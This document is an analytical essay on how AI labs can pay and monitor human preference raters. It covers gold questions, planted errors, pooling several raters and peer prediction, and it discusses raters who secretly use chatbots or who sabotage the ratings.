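*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a laboratory that pays a rater to compare pairs of answers. The rater chooses a quality level η between 0 and 1, the share of pairs she considers carefully, and flips a coin on the rest. Careful work places a burden on her that grows at least as fast as quality does. The laboratory benefits from higher quality, but each improvement helps it no more than the one before.

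If the laboratory could see η, it would choose the level at which its benefit exceeds the wage by the most. It would pay the rater just enough to compensate her for her effort and get her to accept the job. Economists call this outcome the first best. Because η is hidden, the laboratory has to pay according to some measurement of quality, and the rater chooses the η that suits her under that contract. The best outcome the laboratory can achieve with such a contract is called the second best.

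Liu, Wang and colleagues compare two measurements. In expert monitoring, an expert judges a sample of the rater's pairs, and the laboratory counts how often they agree. In self-consistency monitoring, the rater sees some pairs twice without an expert's involvement, and the laboratory counts how often she gives the same verdict. Either way,

chance of agreement on a pair = (1 + *c* × η) / 2

where *c* is how much the measurement reveals about her care. Someone who flips a coin every time agrees on half the pairs. With expert monitoring, *c* for a given pair is 4 × (*p* − ½) × (*p*ₑ − ½), where *p* is the chance that a careful rater prefers the first answer and *p*ₑ is the chance that the expert does. If both chances are 95%, *c* is 0.81. If both are 60%, *c* is only 0.04. With self-consistency monitoring, *c* depends on how often a careful rater changes her mind, and is 0.98 in the researchers'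 main simulation.

Suppose a rater would need $200 more to make a week of careful work worth the extra effort over flipping coins. The laboratory monitors 100 pairs and pays her a fixed amount for each percentage point of agreement, so her pay must be at least $200 higher at a careful rater's agreement rate than at a coin-flipper's.

| Measurement | Coin-flipper agrees | Careful rater agrees | Pay per percentage point | How far luck typically moves a careful rater's pay |
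|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, close calls (60%) | 50% | 52% | $100 | $500 |
| Expert, clear cases (95%) | 50% | 90.5% | $4.94 | $14 |
| Self-consistency | 50% | 99% | $4.08 | $4 |

On close calls, luck changes her pay by $500 in a scheme meant to reward $200 of effort. Most people dislike such a gamble, so the laboratory would have to pay her extra to accept it. This extra payment creates the gap between the ideal and the attainable outcome. A rater who didn't mind risk would need no extra payment, so there would be no gap, however few pairs the laboratory monitored. But this assumes no limits on pay, and on close calls an unlucky rater could owe the laboratory money.

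Monitoring more pairs reduces the role of luck. Liu, Wang and colleagues show that when pay rises steadily with agreement, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of monitored pairs, so four times as many pairs cut it to a quarter. No other kind of contract shrinks it at a faster rate. With a single bonus for reaching a pass mark, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), so going from 100 pairs to 400 cuts it only to about 44%. The bonus does worse because, as the test becomes more precise, the rater can save effort by aiming closer to the pass mark with little risk of missing it.

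Expert monitoring can also be impractical. The researchers used four sets of real preference data to estimate how many pairs an expert would have to inspect to tell a fully careful rater from a less careful one. In three of the sets, most pairs were close calls, and the expert would have to inspect 100 to 500 of them, even on optimistic assumptions. If a rater judges 1,000 pairs a week and the laboratory assesses her weekly, the expert would have to redo a tenth to half of her work, and the laboratory could instead hire experts to do the rating.

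### Careless raters who don't flip coins

Self-consistency monitoring works well in this model because careless raters choose at random, but over-acceptance usually isn't random. Someone who always prefers the longer answer will give the same verdict both times she sees a pair, so her agreement rate is 100%, slightly better than a careful rater's 99%. A buyer who paid for consistency alone would encourage raters to follow a simple rule.

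An expert who knows the facts would catch this rater whenever the longer answer was wrong. Liu, Wang and colleagues accept that expert monitoring can be preferable when the expert is confident and would usually agree with a careful rater, which should be true of many factual questions. Their model is about preferences, on which careful people can legitimately differ, and their case for self-consistency is strongest there.

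The model also assumes that the rater is equally careful with every pair and that the number of pairs is fixed. A real rater may check the dates in one answer and skip the legal claims in the next. The model could represent the time caps that some raters face only by making careful work more burdensome, so a laboratory that tightened the cap would have to pay more for the same quality.

### What makes a good gold question

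In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, much the same team (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) set two requirements for gold questions, which are questions whose answers the buyer already knows. The answer must be certain, because if careful people split evenly on a question, the buyer can't tell a careful answer from a guess. The question must also look like the ordinary work, or raters will save their effort for the gold questions.

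They recommend a few tens of gold questions, or up to a hundred, citing a 2018 study by Alessandro Checco and colleagues for the risk that raters can work together to identify the questions if there are too few. To find candidates cheaply, they use a reward model to predict which answer in each pair people prefer, then pick the pairs with the most confident predictions. On most of the six datasets they tried, the predictions matched the recorded human preference for more than 90% of the most confident tenth of pairs. They suggest that human experts then filter the candidates.

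In their experiment, 90 people on Prolific each chose the safer answer in nine pairs. Two of the nine were gold questions. For half the participants, these were ordinary-looking pairs on which the reward model was almost certain. The rest saw the same pairs with an added instruction to select a particular answer, a common attention check in surveys. Anyone who got both right received a bonus worth half the base payment. The table shows how accurate participants were on the other seven pairs.

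| Type of gold question | Passed both | Failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude that the ordinary-looking questions are better at identifying good raters. The two gaps differ by 4.1 points, but with 45 people in each group and seven pairs per person, chance would typically move that difference by about five points. Because everyone could earn the bonus, the experiment can't show whether gold questions make people more careful. Two questions are also far fewer than the researchers recommend, since someone guessing at random would pass both a quarter of the time.

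A bigger problem for detecting over-acceptance is that the questions with the most certain answers are often the easiest. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) likewise took its four test questions from examples on which people had agreed very closely. Such questions catch raters who don't read the answers, but a rater who reads every answer and checks nothing can pass them. If the reward model favors polished answers as people do, it may even assign high confidence to the wrong answer, and only the expert filter would catch the mistake.

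The buyer needs questions whose answers it is sure of but the rater can't see at a glance. It can make them by taking an expert-verified answer and changing a date or a dose, leaving the rest of the text as polished as before. Liu, Cai and colleagues mention a similar 2011 proposal by David Oleson and colleagues to produce gold questions by altering data that people had already labelled.

### What planted errors do to the rater's calculation

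In the piece-rate example, the buyer audited a random 5% of tasks, and a check had only a one in 250 chance of preventing a penalty. If the buyer instead plants an error in 5% of tasks, and a check finds 80% of planted errors, the chance is 0.05 × 0.80, or one in 25. The table shows how large the penalty for a missed error must be to make checking worthwhile under each contract at $30 an hour.

| Contract | Cost of a check to the rater | Random audits | Planted errors |
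|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | $4.00 | $1,000 | $100 |
| Hourly, unpaid after five minutes | $2.50 | $625 | $62.50 |
| Hourly, no cap | $0.20 (tedium) | $50 | $5 |

If the model's own errors became rarer, the penalties in the random-audit column would rise, but those in the planted-error column would stay the same. Planting errors therefore avoids the increase in cost that Yin and colleagues proved occurs when raters are checked on natural errors.

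The buyer still has to pay for the checking. With a piece rate of $1 and a $100 penalty, a rater who checked every answer would miss one planted error in five and lose an average of $1 per task, her whole pay, so she would quit. To keep her at $30 an hour, the buyer could pay $6 a task and keep the penalty, or replace the penalty with a $100 reward for each planted error she catches and still pay $1 a task. Either way, she would earn about $5 for ten minutes' work. The buyer would also have to include gold questions whose AI answers are correct and penalise her for rejecting them, since otherwise she could win every reward by rejecting everything.

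Uncapped hourly pay needs a much smaller penalty, as long as slow work doesn't put raters at risk of removal.

A buyer can motivate a rater sooner than it can measure how often she accepts wrong answers. A rater who misses half of all errors will usually miss between 36% and 64% of a sample of 50 planted ones. If 5% of tasks contain a planted error and each task takes ten minutes, she needs about 167 hours to see that many. Many projects end or drop raters before then, so the buyer has to judge them on much less evidence.

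### When careless ratings are good enough for the buyer

Buyers can also collect several cheap ratings of each answer and combine them. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2008 study by Snow and colleagues, which found that non-experts' pooled judgments could match experts' on language tasks. Pooling can reduce over-acceptance only if raters miss different errors.

Suppose each rater approves 30 out of 100 wrong answers. If their errors are independent, each rater has a 30% chance of approving any given wrong answer. If their errors are fully shared, all raters approve the same 30 polished answers and reject the other 70. In the mixed case, where their errors are partly shared, all raters approve the same 20 answers, and each approves about 10 of the other 80 at random. The table shows how many wrong answers a majority of raters approve.

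| Raters per answer | Independent errors | Mixed | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 22 | 23 | 30 |
| 9 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 25 | 2 | 20 | 30 |

For $5, a buyer can hire five raters who read quickly for $1 each, or one careful rater who spends ten minutes on the answer at $30 an hour. Each quick rater approves 30 of the 100 wrong answers, and the careful rater approves 20. If the quick raters' errors are independent, a majority of the five approves 16, so the buyer does better with them and the careless work is reasonable for everyone involved. If the quick raters all make the same errors, their majority approves 30, and the buyer should pay for the careful rater instead.

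If raters judge independently and each approves more than half of the wrong answers, a simple majority vote lets through more wrong answers than a single rater would, but the buyer can require more approvals. Suppose quick raters independently approve 60% of wrong answers and 95% of right ones. If the buyer accepts only answers that at least 21 of 25 raters approve, about 1% of wrong answers and 99% of right ones get through. Requiring more approvals doesn't help with an error that every rater misses, because an answer with that error gets as many votes as a right one.

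The same distinction matters in training, where a reward model learns from thousands of pairs. Random ratings make the pattern in the data fainter, but they don't push the model in a particular direction the way a shared preference for polish does. Random errors still do harm. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite estimates that more than 20% of the labels in many preference datasets are noise, and studies in which noisy labels made the resulting models worse.

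Raters tend to share a preference for long, confident answers with citations, which suggests that they make many of the same errors. A buyer can test this by giving several raters the same answers with planted errors. If the raters tend to approve the same faulty answers, hiring more raters on the same terms won't remove those errors.

### Raters who give the work to an AI

Raters who consult the same chatbot will also share its mistakes. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a 404 Media report, draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors who improve OpenAI's models. All three said reviewers are told not to use AI in their work, and two said people had lost their jobs for using it. One described seeing it "all the time". Mercor, which employed two of the three, told 404 Media that its contracts prohibit using language models to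 complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

Reviewers look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and work finished very quickly. Their instructions forbid AI detection tools as unreliable and bar them from telling raters what made them suspicious, since that would make AI use easier to hide. A rater can still guess that speed looks suspicious. If she is paid by the hour, she can have a chatbot do the task in a minute and wait before submitting it, which also earns her more.

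Using AI fits the economic account well, since it saves a rater effort and usually produces a plausible rating. One contractor who lost the job told Cox of needing "a little boost" and finding no joy in the work. Gold questions may not expose raters who use AI, because if the buyer picks the questions on which a reward model is most certain, another AI will probably get them right too. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), language models agreed with trained human annotators more often than 165 crowdworkers did, even though the researchers had disabled copying and pasting and screened for bots. On tasks like those, a rater who secretly used AI could look better than an honest colleague. Disabling copy and paste or showing questions as images reduces AI use but does not end it, according to *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*

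### Choosing at random or picking the worst answer

A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for several companies, told Cox that they either paid no attention and chose at random, or deliberately picked the worst answer to sabotage the training. The contractor had felt guilty about doing this kind of work. In the fuller quotation in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, the contractor doubted that it made much difference, because hundreds of others were rating too. This is one anonymous account, and it doesn't show how common such conduct is.

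A bias towards fluent text can't explain why a rater would choose at random or deliberately pick the worst answer. A rater who chooses at random ignores polish, and one who deliberately picks the worst answer must be able to judge which answer is better.

Satisficing doesn't explain random choice either, because a rater who chooses at random applies no standard to the answers. Random choice does fit the moral-hazard model, in which a rater chooses that way if she isn't monitored and doesn't care about the result. Picking the worst answer doesn't fit even that model, because it takes as much reading as picking the best and earns no more. An economist could add a wish to harm the product to the rater's preferences, but then her resentment or principles would explain the choice, and pay and effort would explain little of it.

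An expert would quickly notice a consistent saboteur, because she would agree with the expert on only 9.5% of clear cases, where a careful rater would agree on 90.5%. But under self-consistency monitoring, she would look like an excellent rater, because she would reliably pick the worse answer both times she saw the same pair.

The contractor who doubts that she makes a difference is only partly right. Suppose honest raters are right 80% of the time. If one rater in ten chooses at random, 77% of all verdicts are right. If that rater instead picks the answer she thinks is worse, she is right 20% of the time and the overall figure falls to 74%. One saboteur among hundreds barely changes the total, but the buyer loses more than her pay, because her verdicts also cancel out those of an honest colleague.

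### Where there is nothing to pay on

All of these contracts depend on the buyer knowing the right answer to some questions. An expert can verify a drug dose and plant a wrong one to test raters. But if experts can't settle whether a legal argument would succeed or a long proof is sound, the buyer has no gold question to use and can't reward a rater for getting it right. Gold questions on easier material may keep her attentive, but they don't show whether she can judge the harder material.

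Peer prediction is meant to work without known answers. It pays a rater according to how her verdicts correlate with other raters', on the theory that people who look closely at the same thing will agree more often than they would by chance. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) adapts the idea to evaluating and training language models. But people can also agree for reasons that take no effort. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) treats a chatbot's answer as such a "cheap signal" and rewards only the agreement between raters that remains after accounting for that answer.

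Raters who all approve well-written answers will likewise agree with each other without checking anything, and ordinary peer prediction would pay them for it. A buyer could try to correct for this, as the 2025 paper does for AI answers, but would have to measure polish separately. The paper's method also has trouble with raters who examine the answer and then misreport what they found, as the saboteur does. The paper concludes that detecting every such strategy may require checking a substantial number of answers against the truth.

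Buyers can instead pay for steps they can see, such as quoting the sentence in a source that supports a claim. But raters may do the visible step without the thinking, as some participants in Holstein and colleagues' experiment did. Paying for the step also doesn't help a rater who reads the right sentence but doesn't understand it.

Another option is to let raters decline without losing pay when they can't tell whether an answer is right. Liu, Cai and colleagues cite a 2016 proposal by Nihar Shah and Dengyong Zhou for payment rules that encourage workers to answer only when they are confident. Those rules also rely on gold questions, so the buyer can reward a rater for recognizing her limits only on questions the buyer already has answers to.
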